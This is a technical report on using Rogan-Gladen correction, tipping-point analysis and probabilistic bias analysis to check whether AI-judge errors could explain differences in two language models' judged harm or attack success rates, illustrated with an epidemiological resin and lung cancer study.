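# Tipping-point and probabilistic bias analysis for comparing the safety of language models

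## Judged harm rates, judge errors and the purpose of bias analysis

Quantitative bias analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how far measurement errors could have shifted a study's result. Epidemiologists developed it for studies in which, for instance, some medical records name the wrong disease or some patients misremember which drugs they took. Enlarging the study does not fix these errors, because each added patient's data is just as likely to be wrong.

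To test the safety of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, testers send it thousands of prompts, many of them meant to draw out dangerous responses. Someone must then decide which responses are harmful. Because experts are slow and expensive, testers often give the labelling to another AI model, called the judge. The judged harm rate is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful.

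Suppose the judge flags 4% of model A's responses and 2% of model B's on the same prompts. If the judge made no errors and there were enough prompts, this would show that B is safer. But A may tend to repeat a dangerous request in full before refusing it, and the judge may sometimes mistake the repetition for compliance. A's rate would then include false alarms that B's does not, and the two models could be equally safe. Bias analysis involves calculating how much worse the judge would have to be on A to produce the whole gap, and assessing whether a difference that large is plausible.

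### The judge's two kinds of mistake

A judge can miss a harmful response, or it can flag a harmless one. Counting these mistakes takes validation labels, which experts give to a sample of responses so that someone can compare them with the judge's own. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, report such a comparison for a judge of safety violations on 1,000 responses:

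| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 63 | 133 | 196 |
| Judge: harmless | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a harmful response, here 63 out of 83, or 76%. The false-positive rate (f) is the probability that it flags a harmless response, here 133 out of 917, or 14.5%. Specificity is 1 − f, so Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, equals Se − f. J is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. Here it is 0.61.

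The judge flagged 19.6% of the responses, although only 8.3% were harmful. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones eleven to one in this sample, so even a moderate false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are harmful responses. Because harm is usually rare in safety testing, overall accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Another judge, tested on the same 1,000 responses, was more accurate (90% against 85%) but caught only 57% of the harmful responses and had a J of 0.49. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is a rescaled J, because it does not depend on the proportion of harmful responses in the sample.

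### From the judged rate to the true rate

Let π be the true harm rate, the share of responses that would count as harmful under the intended definition of harm, applied without error. The judge's flags come from two places. A share π of the responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of those. The remaining share, 1 − π, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of those. The judged harm rate p is the sum:

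p = Se·π + f·(1 − π)

The table above fits: 0.759 × 0.083 + 0.145 × 0.917 = 0.196. Collecting the terms in π gives p − f = (Se − f)·π, and dividing by Se − f gives the true rate:

π = (p − f) / (Se − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and epidemiologists still use it under their names. Its denominator is Youden's J. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) is a short review that gives the same derivation.

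Suppose, as an invented example, that models A and B each answer 10,000 prompts, and the judge flags 400 of A's responses and 200 of B's. The judge has a sensitivity of 51% and a false-positive rate of 1% on both models. If none of A's responses were harmful, the judge would still flag about 100 of them. Each harmful response raises the expected number of flags by 0.51 − 0.01 = 0.50, so the 300 additional flags imply about 600 harmful responses. The judge would be expected to catch 306 of those and wrongly flag 94 of the other 9,400, for a total of 400. The same calculation for B gives about 200 harmful responses, with 102 caught and 98 false alarms. The corrected harm rates are 6% and 2%, a gap of four percentage points, compared with two points between the judged rates.

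For a judge that does better than chance, the formula gives a possible harm rate only when p lies between f and Se. The corrected rate is negative if p is below f and exceeds 100% if p is above Se. (When Se equals f, the formula divides by zero, since the judge's flags carry no information about harm.) For example, combining a judged rate of 4% with the Meta judge's error rates gives a corrected harm rate of −17% (author's calculation). A judge that flags 14.5% of harmless responses would flag more than 4% of a large sample, however many of the responses were harmful, so those error rates cannot apply to that sample. In a small sample with very little harm, chance alone can also push p slightly below f.

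Edwards and colleagues advise leaving such impossible combinations out of a sensitivity analysis. Ruling them out can also bound the judge's error rates without any labeled responses. For example, B's judged rate of 2% means that, sampling noise aside, the judge's false-positive rate on B is at most 2%.

### Random and systematic error

Random error arises because a different sample of prompts would have produced somewhat different counts. It shrinks as the sample grows. If A and B each answer 1,000 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the two-point gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. With 10,000 prompts each, it runs from 1.5 to 2.5 points. Both intervals treat the two sets of responses as independent samples.

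Systematic error comes from the measuring instrument, so adding prompts does not reduce it. If the judge raises too many false alarms on A, it keeps doing so as the sample grows, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. The interval does not account for this error because its formula contains only the sample sizes and the judged rates. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, an epidemiological paper about pesticide studies, concludes that bias analysis is most valuable when conventional intervals are narrow, because those results look ready to act on. Large automated safety tests tend to produce such results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also separate systematic from random error in tests where attackers try to break a model's safeguards.

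Even epidemiologists often skip this step. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it.

### Equal and differential error

Judge error is equal when sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same for both models. Writing the equation for p once for each model and subtracting, the false-positive terms cancel in part and leave

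p_A − p_B = J·(π_A − π_B)

Collot and colleagues use this result to argue for J. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the judged gap equals the true gap multiplied by J, so it is smaller but keeps its direction, provided the judge is better than chance. Their judge, with a J of 0.61, would turn a true gap of two points into a judged gap of about 1.2 points. Sampling noise may then hide a small real difference, but apart from that noise the judge cannot create a difference between two equally safe models.

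Judge error is differential when the judge's sensitivity (Se) or false-positive rate (f) differs between the models. The judged gap can then be too large, too small or have the wrong sign. For a model with true harm rate π, the judged rate minus the true rate is b = f·(1 − π) − (1 − Se)·π, or false alarms minus misses. The judged gap therefore differs from the true gap by b_A − b_B. The table applies different assumptions about the judge to the same judged rates of 4% and 2%.

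| Assumed judge error | True harm rate, A | True harm rate, B | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Se 51% and f 1% on both models | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Se 51% on both; f 3% on A and 1% on B | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.1 |
| f 1% on both; Se 91% on A and 31% on B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0 |

If the judge wrongly flags two more of every hundred harmless responses from one model than from the other, that is enough to account for the whole gap in their judged harm rates. Sensitivity would have to differ much more, 91% against 31%, to produce the same gap, because it affects only the few harmful responses. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate is therefore the main concern.

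A judge can agree with experts on most responses and still reverse a small difference between two models' harm rates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that an agreement rate of r allows the judged rate to be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, a judge could reverse a two-point gap between models A and B unless it agreed with the true labels on more than 99% of each model's responses. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all of the judge's errors on A run one way and all of its errors on B run the other, but it shows that 90% agreement alone cannot establish a two-point difference.

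Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how a scorer's errors varied across prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt wordings, and an automatic scorer (fixed rules, with an AI judge for doubtful cases) marked the answers that made unsupported claims. Over 288 responses the scorer's F1, a common summary of how well flags match true cases, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one wording to 33.3% under another. There were only 48 responses per wording, and a test for unequal false-positive rates was inconclusive (p = 0.105). A check on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence. The difference between two of the wordings was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels and 2.3 points using the reference labels. The reference labels came from another AI model and were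 not checked by a human, so Crayton found only that two automatic labellers disagree more under some prompts than under others.

### Correcting one model at a time

Recent work on AI judges has concentrated on estimating a single model's rate accurately. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the share of a model's answers that a judge marks as correct. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled answers, then compute a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both the test set and the labelled set. The same algebra applies to harm. In simulations with 1,000 test answers, 200 labelled answers, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected rate almost never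 did, except at a few values of the true rate.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same equation to test whether one model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate, then make this second limit stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's label depends on the true label in the same way in the labelled set and the test set. That is reasonable when both sets contain responses from the same model. Applying one set of estimated error rates to two models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both, which is in doubt when the models are being compared. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of responses could break their assumption, and they suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short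 and long responses.

The results of a shared correction also don't show whether it is wrong. With the same Se and f for both models, the corrected gap is the judged gap divided by J, so it always has the same sign as the judged gap and is never smaller. In the third row of the table, the true harm rates are about 2% each and the judge's false-positive rate is 3% on A and 1% on B. A tester who pooled the validation labels would find an average false-positive rate of 2%, and the correction would return 4.1% for A and 0% for B, doubling a gap that is almost entirely false. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in simulations that a shared correction gave a more biased comparison than the raw judge labels when the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other.

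### What bias analysis adds

The best remedy is a large set of validation labels for each model, which lets testers correct each rate separately. Bias analysis is most useful when testers don't have such a set. It has three levels, and Gerlach-Wood and colleagues describe the methods for health research. The first level corrects the result with fixed error rates, called bias parameters. A simple bias analysis uses one set of these rates, and a multidimensional bias analysis repeats the correction with many sets. The second level, tipping-point analysis, searches for the smallest difference in judge error that would remove the observed gap or change the decision. The third, probabilistic bias analysis, draws the error rates many times from probability distributions, called priors, and reports the spread of the corrected results.

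No published study appears to have applied all three to the harm rates of two language models. Crayton comes close, using 200,000 random draws of the scorer's error rates to compare two prompts. Correction reduced the scorer's gap from 11.3 points to 3.2, but there were few labels, so the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The gap in the reference labels was 7.0 points.

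Edwards and colleagues' example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study of the test included 32 people without HIV and recorded one false positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. With no false positives, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative (author's calculation). To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a judge's false-positive rates of 3% on one language model and 1% on another, a tester needs roughly 770 harmless responses with expert labels from each model (author's calculation). A tester with fifty can still use them to help set a prior, along with whatever else is known about the judge.

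Pooled labels pose a different problem, because they fix the judge's average error but not how it divides between the models. In the invented example, the judge has a sensitivity of 51% and an average false-positive rate of 2%, and the judged harm rates are 4% for A and 2% for B. The false-positive rate therefore can't be higher on B than on A, but the split can be anything from 2% on both models to 4% on A and 0% on B. With 2% on both, A is more harmful by 4.1 percentage points. With 4% on A and 0% on B, B is more harmful by 3.9 points. A bias analysis involves working through the splits in between and assessing which are credible.

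When there are no validation labels, Edwards and colleagues suggest using beliefs about sensitivity and specificity, or a range of plausible values. Starting with a tipping point is often better, since finding it requires no prior. Someone still has to decide whether the judge's error rates could plausibly differ between the models by as much as the tipping point requires, using outside evidence such as expert checks of the same judge on other models.

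## Occupational resins and lung cancer: the original method

Epidemiologists often teach bias analysis with a small study of lung cancer among factory workers. Sander Greenland and co-workers published it in 1994, using data from a plant that assembled electrical transformers. They compared people who had died of lung cancer (the cases) with a comparison group (the controls), and used job records to work out who had been in contact with resins. Haine, in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to the bias-analysis software episensr, gives the counts:

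| | Resin exposure recorded | No exposure recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer deaths (cases) | 45 | 94 | 139 |
| Controls | 257 | 945 | 1,202 |

According to the records, 32.4% of the cases and 21.4% of the controls were exposed. Because the researchers selected people by cause of death, the table cannot give a worker's risk of lung cancer, so epidemiologists use the odds ratio instead. The odds of recorded exposure are 45/94 among cases and 257/945 among controls, and their ratio is 1.76. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and for a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the risk in exposed workers divided by the risk in unexposed workers. The conventional 95% confidence interval runs from 1.20 to 2.58. Adjusting for age and year of death made almost no difference (1.77, interval 1.18 to 2.64).

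The structure is the same as in a comparison of two language models. Cases and controls correspond to models A and B, true exposure to harm, and the job records to the judge. Sensitivity is how often the records show exposure for people who worked with resins, and the false-positive rate f is how often they show it for people who did not. The recorded exposure rates of 32.4% and 21.4% correspond to the judged harm rates.

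### Correcting the table once

Suppose that the records have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. The Rogan-Gladen formula also works on counts. If the records show exposure for a of the N people in a group, the number who truly had it is

(a − f·N) / (Se − f)

The corrected number of exposed cases is (45 − 13.9)/0.8 = 38.9, and of exposed controls (257 − 120.2)/0.8 = 171.0. The corrected odds ratio is (38.9/100.1)/(171/1,031) = 2.34.

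The odds ratio rises because false positives make up a larger share of the recorded exposures among controls than among cases. About 103 of the 257 controls recorded as exposed would be false positives (40%), compared with about 10 of the 45 cases recorded as exposed (22%). Removing them lowers the controls' exposure more than the cases'.

A simple bias analysis usually repeats this calculation for several values. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies specificity, again equally in both groups (author's calculation).

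| Specificity | Truly exposed cases | Truly exposed controls | Corrected odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0 | 285.6 | 1.80 |
| 95% | 44.8 | 231.6 | 1.99 |
| 90% | 38.9 | 171.0 | 2.34 |
| 85% | 32.2 | 102.3 | 3.24 |
| 80% | 24.6 | 23.7 | 10.67 |

The odds ratio depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. With specificity held at 90%, raising sensitivity from 75% to 100% lowers the odds ratio only from 2.47 to 2.29. Most controls never worked with resins, so the false-positive rate has the largest effect, as it does when harm is rare.

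Because specificity matters so much, a single scenario with unequal errors can mislead. One published scenario for these data assumes a sensitivity of 90% among cases and 80% among controls, with a specificity of 80% in both groups, and the corrected odds ratio is 9.11. Nearly all of the increase comes from the low specificity, though a reader could mistake it for the effect of the unequal sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, the odds ratio would be 11.0 (author's calculation), so the inequality lowers it.

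As with two judged harm rates, correcting for equal error never shrinks the association. Columbia Public Health's online methods guide *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* criticises researchers who dismiss measurement error by arguing from this fact that the true effect must be even larger. These researchers often have no good reason to assume that the error is equal.

Classification error can remove the association only if it differs between cases and controls. If the sensitivity is 90% in both groups and the specificity is 90% among controls, the odds ratio falls to 1 when the specificity among cases is 77% (author's calculation). The records would then have to wrongly list 23% of unexposed cases as exposed, but only 10% of unexposed controls. That is hard to believe of job records, which employers normally write before anyone falls ill, but it would be easier to believe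 if the researchers had relied on memory. In the handbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, Greenland (2014) uses a study that asked mothers, some of whose babies had died of sudden infant death syndrome, whether they had taken antibiotics during pregnancy. Greenland points out that such a loss may prompt both true and false memories, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity among the cases.

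### From fixed values to random draws

The oldest part of the method is asking how large a bias would have to be to explain a result. Greenland's chapter treats a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and co-workers as a landmark. Some critics had suggested that smokers get lung cancer more often because of some other trait they share, which epidemiologists call a confounder, and not because they smoke. Cornfield and co-workers worked out how strong the confounder would have to be to produce the observed association, and only an implausibly strong one would do. This was a tipping-point argument about a hidden cause rather than faulty measurement. Greenland (1996), in *Basic Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Biases*, later set out correction formulas for misclassification, biased selection of participants and unmeasured confounders.

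Few researchers used these corrections. Of 57 articles from epidemiology journals of about 2001, only one estimated how error in measuring exposure had affected its results. Fixed-value corrections also produce a table of answers without showing which are likely, and each answer assumes that the error rates are known exactly. In 2003 Timothy Lash and Aliza Fink published a procedure for probabilistic bias analysis and applied it to a comparison of two breast cancer treatments. Matthew Fox, Lash and Greenland refined it in 2005 for variables with two values, such as exposed and unexposed, and supplied a program that automated it.

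Lash, Fox and Fink's 2009 textbook, *Applying Quantitative Bias Analysis to Epidemiologic Data*, grew out of their workshop teaching. It starts with simple corrections and ends with correcting for several biases at once. Some of the same people later wrote *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, which advises on conduct and reporting. Fox, MacLehose and Lash (2023) suggest in *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis* that the method is still rare partly because analysts lack software they can easily modify. The 2005 program ran only in SAS and dealt with misclassification. The 2023 code runs in SAS and R, also handles unmeasured confounders, and works from either table totals or individual records.

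### The 2005 algorithm, step by step

The analyst first assigns a prior to each bias parameter, which is a difficult problem in itself. The steps below follow Columbia Public Health's description. The numbers come from one pass through the resin data, in which the sensitivity and specificity drawn are both 90%.

1. **Draw the error rates.** If the error is equal, one sensitivity and one specificity serve both groups. If it may differ, the analyst draws a pair for cases and a pair for controls.

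2. **Rebuild the cells.** The formula above gives 38.9 truly exposed cases and 171.0 truly exposed controls.

3. **Compute the predictive values.** The positive predictive value is the probability that a person with recorded exposure truly had it. The expected true positives among cases are 0.9 × 38.9 = 35.0 and the expected false positives are 0.1 × 100.1 = 10.0, so the value is 35.0/45, or 77.8%. The negative predictive value is the probability that a person without recorded exposure truly had none, and among cases it is 95.9%. For controls the two values are 59.9% and 98.2%.

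4. **Reclassify each record at random.** For each of the 1,341 people, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. A case with recorded exposure becomes unexposed if the number is above 0.778, and a case without recorded exposure becomes exposed if the number is above 0.959. Controls go through the same process with their own predictive values.

5. **Re-estimate the odds ratio.** Suppose the reclassified data contain 36 exposed cases and 176 exposed controls. The odds ratio is then 2.04.

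6. **Add sampling error.** The program draws a number z from a standard normal distribution, multiplies it by the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 0.194 in the original table, and subtracts the product from the logarithm of the new odds ratio. With z = 0.5, the 2.04 becomes 1.85.

7. **Repeat and summarise.** After thousands of passes, the median serves as the estimate, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form the 95% simulation interval. Analysts usually report one interval that reflects only the uncertain error rates and another that includes sampling error.

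Step 3 needs separate values for cases and controls even though the records are equally accurate for both. About 28% of the cases but 14% of the controls were truly exposed, so a recorded exposure is more likely to be correct for a case.

Nobody knows which ten or so of the 45 recorded exposures among cases are wrong, so step 4 uses a different guess in each pass. Reclassifying individual records also keeps each person's other data attached to their record, so the analyst can adjust for age or fit a full regression model in step 5. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (2026) uses the record-level version because its models had to adjust for confounders and apply survey weights. For a judge's labels, each record would be a single response with its prompt and category of harm.

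Steps 6 and 7 combine bias with sampling error more sensibly than adding up worst cases. In the antibiotics study, the conventional interval runs from 1.11 to 1.83. Greenland supposes that an unmeasured confounder multiplies the odds ratio by a factor between 0.80 and 1.33. Combining the extremes gives an interval from 0.83 to 2.29. Treating the confounder's effect as random gives a narrower interval, from 0.96 to 1.97, because the two errors are rarely large at the same time and are as likely to cancel as to add up.

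### The published results

The published simulation of the resin data used 20,000 draws and corrected the table totals instead of reclassifying individual records. Sensitivity and specificity each had a trapezoidal prior, with values between 85% and 95% equally likely and the probability falling to zero at 75% and 100%. Another run allowed error to differ between cases and controls. It kept those priors for the cases but lowered the controls' priors, making them flat between 80% and 90% and zero at 70% and 95%.

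| Analysis | Odds ratio (median) | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.76 | 1.20–2.58 | 2.1 |
| Equal error, without sampling error | 2.47 | 1.87–14.71 | 7.9 |
| Equal error, with sampling error | 2.57 | 1.49–15.00 | 10.1 |
| Unequal error, with sampling error | 3.60 | 1.61–48.92 | 30.5 |

In the run that allowed error to differ between cases and controls, the draws for the two groups had a correlation of 0.8. Greenland calls independent draws grossly unrealistic. The same records describe both groups, so if they are unreliable for one, they are probably unreliable for the other. With identical priors and a correlation of 1, the two groups would have equal error in every draw.

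The upper limits give very little information about the workers. In the equal-error run, the corrected odds ratio depends almost entirely on the specificity drawn. At a sensitivity of 90%, the lower limit of 1.87 corresponds to a specificity of about 98%, the median to 89%, and the upper limit to just under 80% (author's calculation). At specificities that low, almost all the exposed controls are reclassified as false positives and the odds ratio rises steeply, as the last table row of the simple analysis showed. The upper limit of 15 therefore depends on how much probability the analyst gave to specificities just under 80%.

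The lower limit matters more for judging whether resins are associated with lung cancer at all, and it rose from 1.20 to 1.49. Greenland and Paul Gustafson argued in 2006 that allowing for faulty records should not make the association more certain, although this rise seems to suggest that it does. Correcting for equal error can raise the estimate, they argued, but it does not lower the p-value.

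Much of the rise comes from step 6. The standard error of 0.194 is for the uncorrected odds ratio, and dividing by Youden's J enlarges sampling noise along with the signal. At a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the corrected log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.27 (author's calculation). The estimate lies 2.9 standard errors from no association before correction. After correction, it lies 4.4 standard errors away if the analyst keeps 0.194, or 3.1 with 0.27. Newer versions of episensr partly fix this by drawing the true exposure rates and then the corrected cells in each pass. Older versions used only the expected cells.

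The study also had no data on smoking. Haine assumes that 40% to 70% of both exposed and unexposed workers smoked and that smoking multiplies lung cancer deaths by about 5 to 15, and finds a median odds ratio of 1.87 with an interval from 1.09 to 3.25. An analyst correcting for several biases removes them in the reverse of the order in which they arose, starting with faulty records, then biased selection, then confounding. A published analysis that did this for the resin data, with unequal error in the records, gave an odds ratio of 3.92 with an interval from 1.34 to 57.56. That is close to the result for faulty records alone, so smoking and selection added little to the uncertainty.

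### Negative cells and discarded draws

A specificity of 75% would produce at least about 300 recorded exposures among the 1,202 controls, but there are only 257. The formula then gives a negative number of exposed controls, and the program discards the draw. The smallest specificity among controls that avoids this is 945/1,202, or 78.6%. The other limits (a specificity of 67.6% among cases, and sensitivities of 32.4% among cases and 21.4% among controls) lie outside the priors, so they exclude no draws.

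Haine repeats a rule of thumb from Fox, Lash and Greenland's 2005 paper: if the program deletes more than 10% of the draws, the analyst should move the priors upward. In the equal-error run, about 3.7% of the draws fall below 78.6% (author's calculation), well under that limit. In the unequal-error run, the controls' prior starts at 70%, and about 21% of the draws are impossible (author's calculation). Under the rule, the analyst should have revised that prior before reporting a median of 3.60. Discarding these draws also cuts off the lower end of the stated prior, so the result is based on a different prior.

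An earlier edition of *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* also let users keep such draws and set the negative cells to zero. This avoids truncating the prior, but the impossible tables become extreme ones with zero cells.

There is a neat way to see where the limit lies in Marshall (2006), in *A method to automate probabilistic sensitivity analyses of misclassified binary variables*, a comment that shares its title with the 2005 paper. Marshall rescales sensitivity and specificity into "quality indices" that allow for chance. If P is the share of a group with recorded exposure, the indices are

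Q₁ = (Se − P) / (1 − P)  and  Q₀ = (Sp − (1 − P)) / P

If a clerk assigned exposure at random to 21.4% of the controls, the records would have a sensitivity of 21.4% and a specificity of 78.6%, and both indices would be 0. A negative cell therefore means that the drawn values are worse than random assignment on one of the two measures. The corrected odds of exposure in a group equal the recorded odds multiplied by Q₀/Q₁, so the corrected odds ratio is the recorded one multiplied by this factor for cases and divided by it for controls (author's derivation). At a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the factor is 0.81 for cases and 0.61 for controls, and 1.76 × 0.81/0.61 again gives 2.34.

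The indices are useful for judges because a judge can have high specificity and still be of poor quality. If a judge flags 4% of a model's responses, random flagging at that rate would have a specificity of 96%, so a judge with 97% specificity has a Q₀ of only 0.25 (author's calculation). Impossible draws are much more common when harm is rare. For a model with a judged harm rate of 2%, about half the draws from a prior that spreads the false-positive rate evenly between 0% and 4% would be discarded as impossible.

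### How close the method is to a Bayesian analysis

A full Bayesian analysis assigns a prior to every unknown, including the true exposure rates and the odds ratio. It uses a likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each combination of values, to update all of them together. Probabilistic bias analysis has priors for the bias parameters but no likelihood connecting them to the data. For this reason, *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, which used the method to estimate the number of infections, calls it "semi-Bayesian". The paper adds that the two approaches give nearly identical results when the data contain little information about the bias parameters.

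For the resin data, some combinations at the edge of the prior are impossible. If the specificity is 79% and the sensitivity 90%, the formula leaves about seven truly exposed controls, and the simulation records an odds ratio of 35.5. If the specificity is 78%, the simulation discards the draw. Yet a specificity of 78% is compatible with the data. Even if no controls were exposed, the records would show exposure for 264 of them on average, give or take 14, so the observed 257 is an ordinary result (author's calculation). A Bayesian analysis would keep this value, together with a true exposure rate close to zero, and would weight it and nearby values without an abrupt cutoff. Greenland warns that if the priors give impossible combinations more than a negligible probability, the simulation interval will not agree well with the Bayesian one, whether or not the analyst discards them.

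MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, compared probabilistic bias analysis with Bayesian analysis, both in theory and numerically, for case-control studies with misclassified exposure. They found that the two can differ substantially, but that this often involves unrealistic priors and is fairly easy to detect. One warning sign is a large share of discarded draws. Apart from such cases, they judged that the two perform equally well. The equal-error results for the resin data therefore probably approximate a Bayesian analysis fairly well, though less so near the upper limit, and the unequal-error results are doubtful.

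An analyst can also avoid impossible draws by choosing different bias parameters. For the antibiotics study, Greenland assigned priors to the probability that a mother had truly taken antibiotics, given her answer and whether her baby had died. Any values of these probabilities produce a possible table. The mothers' answers give an odds ratio of 1.42 (173 of 775 bereaved mothers recalled antibiotics, and 134 of 797 others). After 250,000 passes the median was 1.2 and the interval ran from 0.37 to 3.4, and several Bayesian calculations gave similar results. In Greenland's view, the interval is so wide that the data add little to the priors. These probabilities depend on how common antibiotic use was, so figures from another population may not carry over, whereas sensitivity and specificity are usually safer to borrow.

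Even when the two methods agree, the simulation interval has a Bayesian interpretation only if we assume no prior knowledge of the association itself. That assumption is seldom true, and some authors use the term "simulation interval" without giving it a precise statistical meaning. Greenland responds that people routinely read the conventional 95% interval the same way, as the range that probably contains the truth. That reading requires the same assumption and also perfect records.

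## Two equally safe systems with different judged attack success rates

The resin simulations needed a prior for every error rate. A tipping point needs none.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give an example of two equally safe systems with different judged attack success rates. The attack success rate is a judged harm rate for adversarial prompts. It is the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that the judge counts as successful. In the example, half of the attempts on each system truly succeed, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the expected judged rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

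These figures determine the judge's error rates (author's calculation). When half of the responses are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (1 − f, where f is the false-positive rate), so an accuracy of 80% implies Se − f = 0.6. The judged rate is the average of Se and f, so Se + f is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. Solving each pair of equations gives Se and f for that system.

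| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judged harm rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes per 100 responses on each system. On system A, it misses 12 harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the judged attack success rate is 4 percentage points too low. On system B, it misses 5 and wrongly flags 15, so the judged rate is 10 percentage points too high.

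Youden's J is also 0.6 for both systems, so choosing a judge by J would not have prevented the problem. When J is equal, the judged gap is J times the true gap plus the difference in false-positive rates. Here the true gap is zero and the false-positive rates differ by 14 points, so the judged gap is 14 points whatever the true harm rate is.

With 100 prompts per system, this false gap is 2.0 standard errors, on the edge of conventional significance. With 1,000 prompts, it is 6.3.

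### Judges that err more on one system

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case. Researchers who tested several models noticed that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which their judges often mistook for harm. One judge used fixed rules and the other was GPT-4, so even two quite different judges could agree and be wrong. These false positives, which were rare on other models, made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was. Chouldechova and colleagues give no error rates, so a reader cannot correct the comparison.

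In another set of results from the same researchers, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With the rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge built on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Sonnet was therefore 16 points worse under the first judge and 28 points better under the second. If both judges labelled the same responses using the same definition of harm, at least one of these gaps is wrong by 22 points or more (author's calculation).

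Judge errors can also vary with features that differ between models, such as response length. In one widely used safety benchmark, the measured attack success rate fell as testers allowed longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors caused the drop, because adding text to the end of a harmful response should rarely make it harmless. Other researchers have found that AI judges favour their own outputs. Studies of attacks seldom check the judge separately for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing this and reporting the results.

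A comparison of attack success rates can be invalid even if the judge makes no errors. One study compared rates of 89% and 31%, but the first came from the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt and the second from a single response. This comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which requires the two rates to estimate comparable quantities. The prompts can also be the problem. When they examined one benchmark's ten "harmful" prompts about politics, they found only one where answering would clearly violate the provider's policy.

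A tipping-point analysis covers only the judge's errors, so these checks come first. Sampling many responses per prompt also raises the chance of a false alarm on that prompt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses to the same prompt. The error rates in the analysis must therefore refer to the unit the testers counted, whether a response or a prompt.

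### The tipping line

Suppose that both models have the same true harm rate, π. Writing the misclassification equation once for each model and subtracting gives

p_B − p_A = π·(Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − π)·(f_B − f_A)

The gap in judged attack success rate between two equally safe models is thus the average of the differences in the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless responses, respectively. In the Microsoft example, both differences are 14 points and half the responses are harmful, so the gap is 14 points. If only 1% of responses were harmful, a difference in false-positive rates would count 99 times as much as an equal difference in sensitivity.

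The tester does not know π, but can calculate it from A's judged rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula after assuming a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for A. Putting this π into the misclassification equation for B gives a straight line of possible error rates for B. The two models are equally harmful at every point on the line, so this report calls it the tipping line.

Take an invented case in which the judge flags 2% of A's responses and 4% of B's, and has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% on A. A's true harm rate is then 0.01/0.84, or 1.19%. For B to have the same true rate, the judge's errors on B must satisfy

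0.04 = 0.0119·Se_B + 0.9881·f_B

| Judge's sensitivity on B | False-positive rate on B that removes the gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% |
| 85% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 3.3% |
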